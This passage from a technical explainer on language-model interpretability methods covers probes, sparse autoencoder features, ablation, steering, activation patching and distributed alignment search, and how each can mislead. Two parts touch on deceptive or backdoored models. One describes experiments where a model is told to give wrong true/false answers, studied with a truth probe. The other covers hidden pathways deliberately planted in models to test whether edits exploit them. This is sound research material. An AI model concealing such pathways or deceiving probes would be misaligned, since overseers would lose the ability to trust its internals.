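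The two collections also define the second text differently. In the CV data, an applicant's gender affects education and work experience, so changing the gender can change those too. Such a pair is reasonable for studying what would follow if the applicant had been a man. But showing that a model rejected an applicant because it detected that she was a woman requires keeping the qualifications fixed, since otherwise the model may have responded to the different work experience.

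LIBERTy also shows that a total effect can reveal little about representation. In the workplace-violence data, changing a nurse's age moved GPT-4o's predicted probabilities by 0.30 in total, compared with 1.05 for a small Qwen model trained on the data. Toker and colleagues think training against bias probably explains such low figures, although GPT-4o responded slightly more to race than Qwen did. GPT-4o may represent a nurse's age well but use it little in this task.

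### Testing a feature's label

Changed inputs can also test whether a feature's label is right. In the standard test, which Tigges and colleagues used on their neuron descriptions, a second language model predicts from the label which passages activate the feature. The result depends heavily on how researchers score the predictions. Every passage that activates a spider feature mentions an animal, so the label "animal" would score as highly as "spider" if researchers used only those passages. A good score should fall if researchers make the concept too broad, by marking random extra inputs as examples of it, or too narrow, by unmarking some real examples. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that most of the scores in use fail at least one of these checks.

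A second test generates new texts that should activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, do this without using a label for the feature, so a badly worded label can't affect the result. They show a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, ask it for 10 similar ones, and count how many of these activate the feature. They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features that scored well on the standard label test, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

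Flaws in the new texts do not explain most of these failures. In blind comparisons with the original passages, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable, compared with 83% of real activating passages. About 6% of the well-labelled features therefore missed at least half of the cases their label should cover. The true share could be higher, because the researchers excluded rare features and those that needed a long context. Larger SAEs did worse on average, which is what splitting and absorption would produce.

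The third test is to look for texts that activate the feature even though the concept is absent. This is the most direct way to check whether the feature responds to something that merely correlates with the concept, and it has cast doubt on some ambitious feature labels.

### Features that track wording

Several research groups have reported SAE features for reasoning. They usually compare text in which a model reasons step by step with ordinary text, and pick the features whose activations differ most. But step-by-step reasoning contains many more phrases such as "wait" and "let's break this down". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such features respond to the reasoning or to the phrases.

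The researchers worked with six open models and 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature, and measured how much its activation rose. Between 45% and 90% of the features rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% rose by at least 0.8, a large effect. Both ranges are somewhat high because the researchers tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest result.

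For 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted words, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what the feature detected and wrote counterexamples. Some were texts that matched the guess but contained no reasoning, and others were paraphrases of real reasoning that left out what Gemini had guessed. Gemini had up to ten rounds for each feature and found both kinds of counterexample for all 248. Many of the features responded to openings such as "I need to figure out", or to the formal style of "We are given".

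Ma and colleagues trace this to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a reasoning activation contains a fixed cue of size 1, such as the direction for "wait", and variation of total size 1 spread over 100 perpendicular directions, because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. Each of those directions then has a value of about 0.1. If the SAE has one feature for each direction, minimising the loss shrinks every value by λ/2, where λ is the penalty weight, and sets anything smaller than that to zero. With λ = 0.4, the cue keeps a value of 0.8, while about 95 of the 100 other values become zero. The SAE therefore keeps the shared cue but loses most of the variation between pieces of reasoning.

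The result is strong evidence against trusting a "reasoning" label based on comparing two kinds of text, but weaker evidence that models have no internal representation of reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that the information could be spread over many features. Their standard is also strict, because a determined search might find a few counterexamples for almost any feature. Running the same search on features for simpler concepts would show how much of the failure is specific to reasoning.

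### Probes that track format

Probes can fail in the same way. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive reasoning, inductive reasoning and abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation). They used 250 questions of each kind. At layer 32 of 40, the probe classified held-out questions with 100% accuracy.

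But each kind of question came from a different benchmark, with its own topics and style, and the abductive questions had two answer options while the others had four. A probe for the benchmark also scored 100%. When the researchers removed everything in the activations that they could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response, the reasoning probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

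The experiment doesn't establish Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that the probe had detected only format. Every deductive question came from one benchmark and every inductive question from another, so removing the differences between benchmarks from the activations also removes any real difference between the kinds of reasoning. The probe would have fallen to chance whether it had detected format or reasoning. The researchers concede that their control may have removed a genuine signal. They do show that 100% accuracy on this dataset is no evidence that the model represents kinds of reasoning, and that adjusting the activations afterward can't fix the design. A better dataset would use the same format, vocabulary and number of options for all three kinds of reasoning, applying the idea of a matched pair to a whole benchmark.

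### Scores for individual tokens

Making pairs requires a guess about which concept matters. Token attribution can suggest one by scoring how much each input token contributes to the output. A common version uses the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if the token's embedding changed slightly. A single backward pass computes the gradient for every token, so this is a quick way to find the parts of a long prompt that are worth editing.

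However, a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. Suppose a prompt contains two clues that the animal is a spider, with strengths a and b, and that the output is a + b up to a maximum of 1. When both clues are fully present, a = b = 1 and the output is at its maximum. A slight change to either clue has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Yet removing both clues would reduce the output to zero. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient while raising both clues together from 0 to 1. In this example, each clue's gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second, so each clue scores 0.5. The scores now add up to the full effect, but they depend on the choice of starting point, and a word has no obvious zero point.

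Tiwari and colleagues note that gradients can also be large for parts of an input that don't distinguish one answer from another. Attention weights, an alternative to gradients, describe how much each position draws on earlier ones. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers have disputed since 2019 whether these weights explain a model's output at all.

Abraham and colleagues point out that even accurate token scores are hard to connect to concepts that aren't simple properties of the input. In the leg-counting prompt, we would expect a high score for "webs" whether the model identified a spider or went straight from the words to "8".

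## Changing the feature to test what it does to the answer

To isolate one feature's effect on the answer, researchers keep the text the same and run the model up to some layer. They edit the activation there, and the remaining layers compute an answer from the edited activation.

### Three kinds of edit

Ablation removes a feature. If the feature is a direction d of length 1, the researcher subtracts its contribution:

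h′ = h − (d · h)d

Removing the whole component of h = (3, 1) along the "spider" direction (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.44, −1.08). The usual way to ablate an SAE feature is to subtract fd, where f is the feature's value and d is its direction. In the three-direction dictionary described earlier, "spider" had a value of only 1.25, so subtracting fd leaves (2.25, 0), which still has a projection of 1.35 on the "spider" direction. Ablating the SAE feature therefore removes less than half of the 2.6 that a linear readout would find in h.

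Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αd

The researcher chooses α and adds the same amount on every prompt, whatever the feature's value was before. A negative α weakens the feature.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, gives the feature the value it has on another input. If h_b is the activation on the receiving prompt and h_s the activation on the source prompt, then

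h′ = h_b + (d · h_s − d · h_b)d

Suppose the activation on the dog prompt is (1, −1), which has a projection of −0.2 onto d. Patching from the dog prompt into the spider prompt subtracts 2.8d from (3, 1) and gives (1.32, −1.24). This activation matches the dog prompt along d and the spider prompt perpendicular to d.

Interchange allows more exact predictions than ablation. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, with the hypothesis that one activation holds the sum of the first two. On the input 1, 3, 5, the network outputs 9. On 4, 5, 6, the activation should hold 4 + 5 = 9, so inserting that value into the first run should change the output to 9 + 5 = 14. Any other output would count against the hypothesis. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the output matches the prediction.

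All three edits require a direction to start from. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one. It starts with a random direction, performs the interchange on many pairs of prompts, and adjusts d by gradient descent to make the predicted outputs more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed. The loss is

L(d) = −(1/N) Σ log p(cₖ | xₖ, h′ₖ)

where xₖ is the receiving prompt of pair k, h′ₖ is its patched activation, and cₖ is the output that the hypothesis predicts, such as "4" when the source prompt is about a dog. Researchers then measure accuracy on new pairs. DAS can also learn several directions at once and interchange them together.

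DAS learns a direction because a concept may be spread over many neurons. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) recall a small network that compares pairs of objects. The network carried out a simple symbolic procedure exactly, but only in combinations of neurons, so patching individual neurons would have missed it. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) use DAS as a reference for judging probes because it selects a direction for its effect on the output. Selecting directions this way also makes DAS prone to finding effects that the model doesn't ordinarily produce.

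### Necessity, sufficiency, specificity and recovery

A feature is necessary for an answer if the model stops giving the answer when the feature is ablated. It is sufficient if inserting it into a prompt that lacks it produces the answer. If a model has two copies of "spider" and either is enough to produce "8", each copy is sufficient but not necessary. A feature for "number of legs" may be necessary for "8" but not sufficient, because inserting it into a prompt about dogs would give "4".

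An edit is specific if it changes the answers that depend on the concept and little else. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "dog" should change the model's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 4, but not its answer about the capital of France. An equally large edit along an unrelated direction should not produce "4". Without that control, we can't rule out that the answer changed only because the edit disrupted the model.

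In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out that an ablation has only two settings, with the concept either present or erased. So it can show that a model uses a concept, but not how the answer depends on the concept's value. An interchange can show this, because the expected answer is different for each animal swapped in.

Recovery measures how far a patch moves the output from its value on the receiving prompt to its value on the source prompt:

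recovery = (y_patched − y_b) / (y_s − y_b)

Let y be the logit of "8" minus the logit of "4". Suppose y is −2 on the dog prompt, which receives the patch, and 4 on the spider prompt, which is the source. If inserting the "spider" feature raises y to 1, recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. The logit of "8" is then higher than that of "4", so interchange accuracy counts the patch as a complete success, although it produced only half of the change. A patch that raised y to −0.5 would count as a complete failure, despite a recovery of 0.25.

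Recovery can rise above 1 or fall below 0, because a patch may overshoot the source prompt's output or push the model the opposite way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes both possibilities and treats a pattern of results as stronger evidence than any single score. In that pattern, patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, patching unrelated states does neither, and the results hold on new kinds of prompt.

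### Holding the feature at its old value

Editing a feature on one prompt shows how the feature can affect the answer. To measure how much of a concept's effect passes through the feature, a researcher has to combine an edit with a change to the text.

Suppose that changing a CV from a man's to a woman's raises a model's probability of rejection by 0.30. The researcher runs the woman's CV again, but holds the feature for the applicant's sex at the value it had on the man's CV. The probability is now only 0.10 higher than for the man. The other 0.20 passed through the feature. In symbols, with x for the man's CV and x′ for the woman's,

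total effect = y(x′) − y(x) = 0.30

direct effect = y(x′, f held at f(x)) − y(x) = 0.10

effect through f = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

This test connects the three steps of the argument. Changing the text establishes that the concept is present in the input, the feature's response to that change is evidence that the model represents the concept, and the part of the effect on the answer that disappears is evidence that the model uses that representation.

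A related test keeps the man's CV and inserts the feature's value from the woman's. Geiger and colleagues define the indirect effect this way. The two tests agree if the feature's effect adds to the effects of everything else, but not otherwise. Suppose that switching from the man's CV to the woman's raises both f and another feature g from 0 to 1, and that y = 0.1g + 0.2fg, so y rises by 0.30. Holding f at 0 on the woman's CV reduces the rise to 0.10, so 0.20 depended on f. But inserting f = 1 into the man's CV has no effect, because g is still 0 there. Researchers should therefore say which test they used, and preferably report both.

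The calculation also depends on several assumptions. The CVs must differ only in the applicant's sex, or the total effect will include something else. The feature must represent sex and little else. If the same direction also represents the applicant's profession, and the new CV suggests a different one, then some of the 0.20 is due to profession. The researcher must hold the feature at its old value wherever later layers could use it, which may mean at several token positions. Finally, later layers must process the old value combined with the rest of the new activation as they would a normal activation.

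Even when all of this holds, the remaining 0.10 isn't evidence of a fair decision. If the pair differs only in the applicant's sex, then sex caused that part too, but not through the feature. The test measures only the effect that passes through one feature, which may be less than the concept's whole effect.

Mediation analysis is harder in studies of people than in neural networks, because researchers usually can't set the mediator and have to assume that nothing unmeasured affects both it and the outcome. Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers can measure and set every quantity inside a network exactly.

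The test becomes trivial if it replaces too many activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves that replacing the activations at every position of a layer reproduces the total effect exactly, provided the two prompts have the same length and line up token by token. This is true of every layer, so finding that layer 20 carries the whole effect doesn't distinguish it from any other layer. Replacing the activations at only some positions can produce more than the total effect. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, patching just the adjective and verb of a film review moved the judgment about 20% further than replacing the entire review.

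### Later layers that offset an ablation

Ablating a feature may barely change the answer even though the model was using it, because other parts of the model may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated single attention layers and found that another layer compensated. They also found that late feed-forward layers normally lower the probability of the most likely token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated individual attention heads and found compensation on the full range of text used to train the models, though it was imperfect, noisy and varied from head to head.

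*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for this than a backup system that switches on when something breaks. Suppose a feature adds 4 to the logit of the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts a quarter of whatever the feature adds, so the net contribution is 3. Ablating the feature also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 4. The later neuron appears to have repaired a quarter of the damage, but only because its subtraction fell from 1 to 0.

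The researchers tested whether later parts of a model act as a backup that switches on when the main neurons are changed. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect of a statement's truth on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal values towards their values on the opposite statement, and measured what later neurons and other directions contributed at each step. The contribution of a backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 instead changed roughly in proportion to the edit, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range.

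Ahmad and colleagues concede that other smooth curves might fit as well. They studied a single task, measured the verdict at a single token, and chose later directions whose weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "lie". On a second task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same rule, so other kinds of compensation remain possible. Their result explains much of what looked like repair in these cases, but it doesn't rule out real backups elsewhere.

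Researchers shouldn't rely on a single ablation. Editing the feature at several strengths shows whether later components respond in proportion. Ablating the feature together with its suspected backups can reveal an effect the backups had hidden. In the models with two main neurons, for instance, editing both produced a larger response in the later directions than editing either one alone.

### What to put in a feature's place

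Ablating a feature means replacing its value with another, because the model can't run without a number there. Common replacements are zero, the feature's average over a dataset, and its value on a randomly chosen input (resampling). Geiger and colleagues also list adding random noise. These methods can have opposite effects, though researchers often treat them as different ways of doing the same thing.

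Ahmad and colleagues put them all on one scale. Take a neuron with one value on a true statement and another on a matched false one. Let m be the midpoint of the two values and Δ the false statement's value minus the true one's. Replacing the neuron's value on the true statement with v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the value from the false statement.

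If the neuron is at 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, then m = 4 and Δ = −2. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −4, which pushes it four times as far to the "false" side of the midpoint as the false statement does, rather than just removing "true". Setting it to a dataset average of 4.5 gives λ = 0.5, which only halves the signal. On another pair, where the values are 4.1 and 3.9, the same average gives λ = 5 and makes the signal five times stronger. With resampling, λ depends on which input supplies the value.

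When a matched input exists, a researcher can use the midpoint. Without one, they can try several replacement values and report whether the conclusion changes. Zero is a reasonable choice for an SAE feature, which is zero on most text, but a poor one for a neuron or direction whose usual value is far from zero.

### Edits outside the normal range

Even a replacement value taken from a real input can produce an activation that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a geometric explanation. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the origin. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box whose sides are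 parallel to the coordinate axes.

The paper measured this for three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and DAS. In all three, the changed activations differed from natural ones more than two sets of natural activations differed from each other. This difference can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v added to a natural activation h satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and v has no further effect. It is a problem if v triggers computation that ordinary inputs never do.

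The paper adds a penalty to DAS training that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence between the two without lowering accuracy. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, so a smaller total doesn't guarantee that the harmful part is gone.

Researchers can also check afterwards how unusual their edits were. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared each edited activation in Google's Gemma 3 with the original, using the ratio of their lengths and their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The cosine similarities were above 0.99 and the lengths were within about 10% of each other, similar to the differences between natural activations at the same position.

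That is only limited reassurance, because cosine similarity barely reflects what the model is processing. Natural activations from different trials had cosines of about 0.997 or more with one another. The paper's better argument is that its edits moved activations by similar amounts at several token positions, but only those at one position had the expected effect on the model's stated confidence. The effect of general disruption would probably not have been limited to one position.

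*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* gives a stronger reason to distrust distance checks. In it, Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four pretrained models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but some edits activated them. Liu and Chen then took the edits that produced the expected answer and tried to identify which had worked through a hidden pathway, using the distance from the edited activation to its nearest natural neighbour. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", this method had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing, because the misleading edits tended to be closer to natural activations than the sound ones.

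### Steering too hard

Steering can most easily leave the normal range because α has no natural limit. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* mentions experiments that multiplied features by up to 15.

Very large edits can also erase almost everything else in the activation, because each layer of a transformer rescales the residual stream before using it. Adding 100 times the "spider" direction d = (0.6, 0.8) to (3, 1) gives (63, 81), which is (0.61, 0.79) after rescaling to length 1. That is almost the same as d, and adding 100d to any other small activation would give nearly the same result. Later layers would have very little information about the rest of the prompt. If the model then wrote "spider spider spider", this would show that the direction promotes the word, but not that the model had been using the direction to count legs.

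Effects at high strength are also a poor guide to effects at normal strength. In the true-or-false experiment, later directions responded roughly linearly to the edit while the edited neurons stayed between their values on the two matched statements. Beyond that range the responses levelled off, and Ahmad and colleagues don't claim the rule holds there. A researcher should start with the range of values the feature takes on real prompts, raise α gradually, and check at each step that the model still answers unrelated questions correctly. Steering along random directions of the same length shows how much of the change any edit of that size would cause.

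### Waking a dormant pathway

The earlier two-coordinate example showed that an interchange of normal size can mislead by combining two unrelated directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input using three hidden units. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries the input to the output, because the first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is always 0.

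If the receiving input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching the third unit changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Patching instead along the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0), changes the activation to (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the third unit has not changed. Because the first unit differs between the two inputs, this patch also changes the second unit, which no ordinary input would activate.

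They then found a case in GPT-2 Small. When a prompt introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model represents which name came first, and that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes little to this. The researchers still used DAS to look for a direction in that block that encodes the order of the names. They measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means no preference and more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name.

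| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Share of answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

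Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction within it nearly halved the model's preference for that answer. The block turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations don't affect anything later. Removing the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions eliminated most of the direction's effect. Later layers ignore that part, so removing it should make no difference unless the part serves to activate something else. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in a similar test, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful representation of the names' order.

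In their reply, Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real activations vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction will usually include an ignored part. They apply the test to the third unit of the small network, which obviously carries the signal. Removing the ignored part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject the third unit.

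This calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length, but the interchange formula requires a direction of length 1. When (0, 0.4, 0.2) is rescaled to that length, patching changes the output to 5, so the third unit passes the test. The illusory direction also passes, because removing its ignored part leaves a multiple of the same vector, so the test can't distinguish the two in such a small network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where later layers can use up to 768 dimensions of the block's output. The reply is still right about the general point that having an ignored part isn't enough to make a direction wrong.

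Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak. The patch flipped only 4.2% of answers in a task that the model gets right 91.6% of the time, while their own work with DAS often reaches about 85%. They take this to mean that DAS found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components often share one signal, so a component that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone, because three such components together would flip it.

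A deeper disagreement is about what the block contains. It could hold two signals about the names' order that normally cancel out, in which case the patch separates two signals that were really there. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but find it implausible, since their argument implies that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would need such a pair. The disagreement makes little difference to explaining an answer. The third link of the chain requires the block to carry the names' order to the answer, and in both accounts the block as a whole did not do this on ordinary prompts. The direction could still be useful to someone who only wants to control the output.

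### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

The table suggests a simple check, which is to compare a learned direction with the whole activation it belongs to. *Whose Effect Is It?* develops this comparison. Suppose the activation changes by Δ between two prompts, and w is the direction in which a change raises the output fastest. For small changes, patching along a direction d of length 1 has an effect of

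(w · d)(d · Δ)

Patching everything has an effect of w · Δ. If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the whole patch has an effect of 1, but patching only along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, because it leaves out a perpendicular part whose effect is −0.21. If w is (0, 1) instead, the whole patch has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This is the dormant pathway again. A method that selects for larger effects will tend to choose the halfway direction in both cases.

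DAS does this in practice. Tanyel and Ayvaz, who wrote the paper, trained it on 90 tasks in 14 models, first on the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation gives exactly the total effect. With the usual loss, the DAS direction's effect exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction's could. In the typical case for each model, it was 1.6 to 3 times too large. When they changed only the loss, so that it aimed for the total effect instead of rewarding larger effects, the typical error fell to 3%.

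Inside the network, the DAS patch had a larger effect than the whole-activation patch at about 90% of the 18,221 places tested. In a film review containing the verb "cherished", patching the verb's whole activation at layer 10 produced 9% of the review's total effect on the model's judgment, while patching only the DAS direction there produced 86%. When the researchers repeated the DAS patch with all later attention weights fixed at their original values, its effect fell to 9%, so the patch had worked mainly by making later positions attend more to the verb.

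They recommend reporting the effect of changing the whole activation beside the effect of each learned direction. If the direction's effect is larger, the excess shouldn't count as evidence about that place in the network. If the ​whole activation has no measurable effect but the direction does, the direction isn't evidence that the model uses that place. The check takes only a few extra runs. However, it compares only the sizes of the effects, so a wrong direction can pass. In the three-unit network, the illusory patch would pass because it has exactly the same effect as the whole patch. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole activation, so part of its effect would count as excess.

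Liu and Chen propose a different check, which is to rerun the edited model while keeping every later feed-forward neuron within the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If the answer disappears, it depended on unusual activity. The check identified misleading edits with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathways they had added pushed individual neurons out of range. It worked much less well when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, with an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of neuron activity with natural ones helped in most of these cases.

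In the same experiments, DAS readily used such pathways. Liu and Chen trained it for the "he" or "she" task on models with pathways of the more visible kind, and 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers during training reduced that share from nearly all to less than 5%.

It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only with a version of DAS deliberately barred from the directions most likely to be genuine. Tanyel and Ayvaz found effects, most of them small, at 4,300 places in unmodified models where the whole activation had no measurable effect of its own. The two results don't necessarily conflict. About three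 quarters of the combined effect at those places came through changes in attention, so a check that restricts only feed-forward neurons could miss much of it.

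## Experiments that read and alter the same feature

Probing tests whether a feature can be decoded from a model's activations, while editing tests whether changing a feature changes the model's answer. The results support the same claim only if both concern the same feature on the same kind of prompt, so several groups have trained a probe and then edited the feature it detects.

### Amnesic probing

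Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran an early version of this experiment in *Amnesic Probing* to test whether BERT uses grammar to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, projected the probe's directions out of the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how much its accuracy fell.

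Removing many directions will damage a model whatever those directions represent, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Removing part-of-speech information may also remove information correlated with it, so they added the correct labels back as extra inputs, retrained the later part of the network, and measured how much accuracy returned.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word-prediction accuracy afterwards | Same number of random directions removed |
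|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal, which was high because BERT could see the word it had to predict. Removal had a similar pattern of effects when the word was hidden. A probe found the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had no clear relation to how much removal lowered BERT's accuracy, though six are too few to rule one out.

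The number of directions removed is a problem, because BERT's activations have only 768 coordinates. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for fine-grained part of speech. The procedure removed 765 directions, and accuracy fell to 14.6%. When 765 random directions were removed instead, it fell to 4.9%. By the original study's standard, this run gave no evidence that BERT uses part of speech.

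They then tried a gentler method, which removes one direction per label, computed as the average activation for that label minus the average for all the others. Removing only these 45 directions still reduced the probe's accuracy to near chance. Word-prediction accuracy fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after removing 45 random directions. BERT therefore seems to use part of speech, but much of the original fall to 12.3% probably came from removing other information too.

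### The features behind a truth probe

Even if a probe's direction affects the answer, some of what aligns with that direction may not contribute. Tiwari and colleagues examined this in the truth-probe experiment mentioned earlier. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to respond to each with the wrong answer ("True" or "False"), and recorded the layer-20 activation at the last token of the prompt. Their probe was a direction that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

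They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways:

alignment with the probe = |w · dᵢ|

sensitivity of the output = average of |∂M/∂fᵢ|, where M = logit("True") − logit("False")

Here w is the probe's direction, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the feature's value. The sensitivity is a gradient like those used in token attribution, but for a feature instead of a token.

Only 7 of the 50 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 50 to which the output was most sensitive, though chance would give less than one. For cutoffs from 16 to 200 features, the overlap was between 11% and 14%.

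Ablating 16 features shared by both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features aligned only with the probe. Ablating 54 shared features flipped 27%, while ablating random features flipped 1%.

Tiwari and colleagues also checked that the model's output was still coherent after the edits, and every answer was still either "True" or "False". This is a lenient test, since a damaged model could still output one of two words. They also measured the size of the edits. The 16 shared features made up 5.7% of the activation's length on average. The 16 features most aligned with the probe made up 13.9%, yet removing them flipped fewer answers, so the amount removed doesn't explain the difference.

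Ablating the shared features flipped some answers but did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. Tiwari and colleagues explain that these features carry evidence that a statement is true, so removing them pushes the model towards "False" whether or not "False" is correct. For example, if M is 1 and the features contribute 1.5 to it, removing them lowers M to −0.5 and changes the answer to "False", even if the statement is true.

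The model's starting answers exaggerate this imbalance. It answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the ablation, so there were few "False" answers to flip. The ablation changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. The many "True" answers also show that the model was not lying consistently, since its accuracy would then have been near zero. The experiment found features that affect the verdict, but it doesn't show that any of them represents deception.

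Alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which features mattered, partly because it ignores how active a feature is. Suppose one feature has an alignment of 0.9 but an average value of 0.1, while another has an alignment of 0.3 and an average value of 5. They contribute 0.09 and 1.5 to the probe's readout, so removing the less aligned feature changes the readout much more. Ablating 16 features chosen by their contribution to the readout flipped 17.6% of answers, and removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1%, so the probe had found a direction that affected the answer.

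*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features similar to a probe's direction steer models about as well as the features that correlate best with the behaviour. This is compatible with Tiwari and colleagues' result because steering adds a direction whether or not the feature was active, so it can succeed with a feature whose removal would change nothing.

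### How a penalty changes what a probe finds

Sometimes the probe's whole direction is wrong. Emneby and colleagues show how this happens when the concept is a number, such as a person's year of birth, and the probe is a linear regression. They describe the activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset, so the regression can fit the weight on each direction separately.

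For one direction, let zⱼ be the activation's coordinate on example j and tⱼ the number to predict, both measured from their averages. The regression chooses the weight w that minimises

Σ (wzⱼ − tⱼ)² + λw²

The second term is a penalty on large weights. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w(Σzⱼ² + λ) = Σzⱼtⱼ. Dividing both sides by the number of examples, n, gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

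where the covariance is between the coordinate and the target, and the variance is that of the coordinate.

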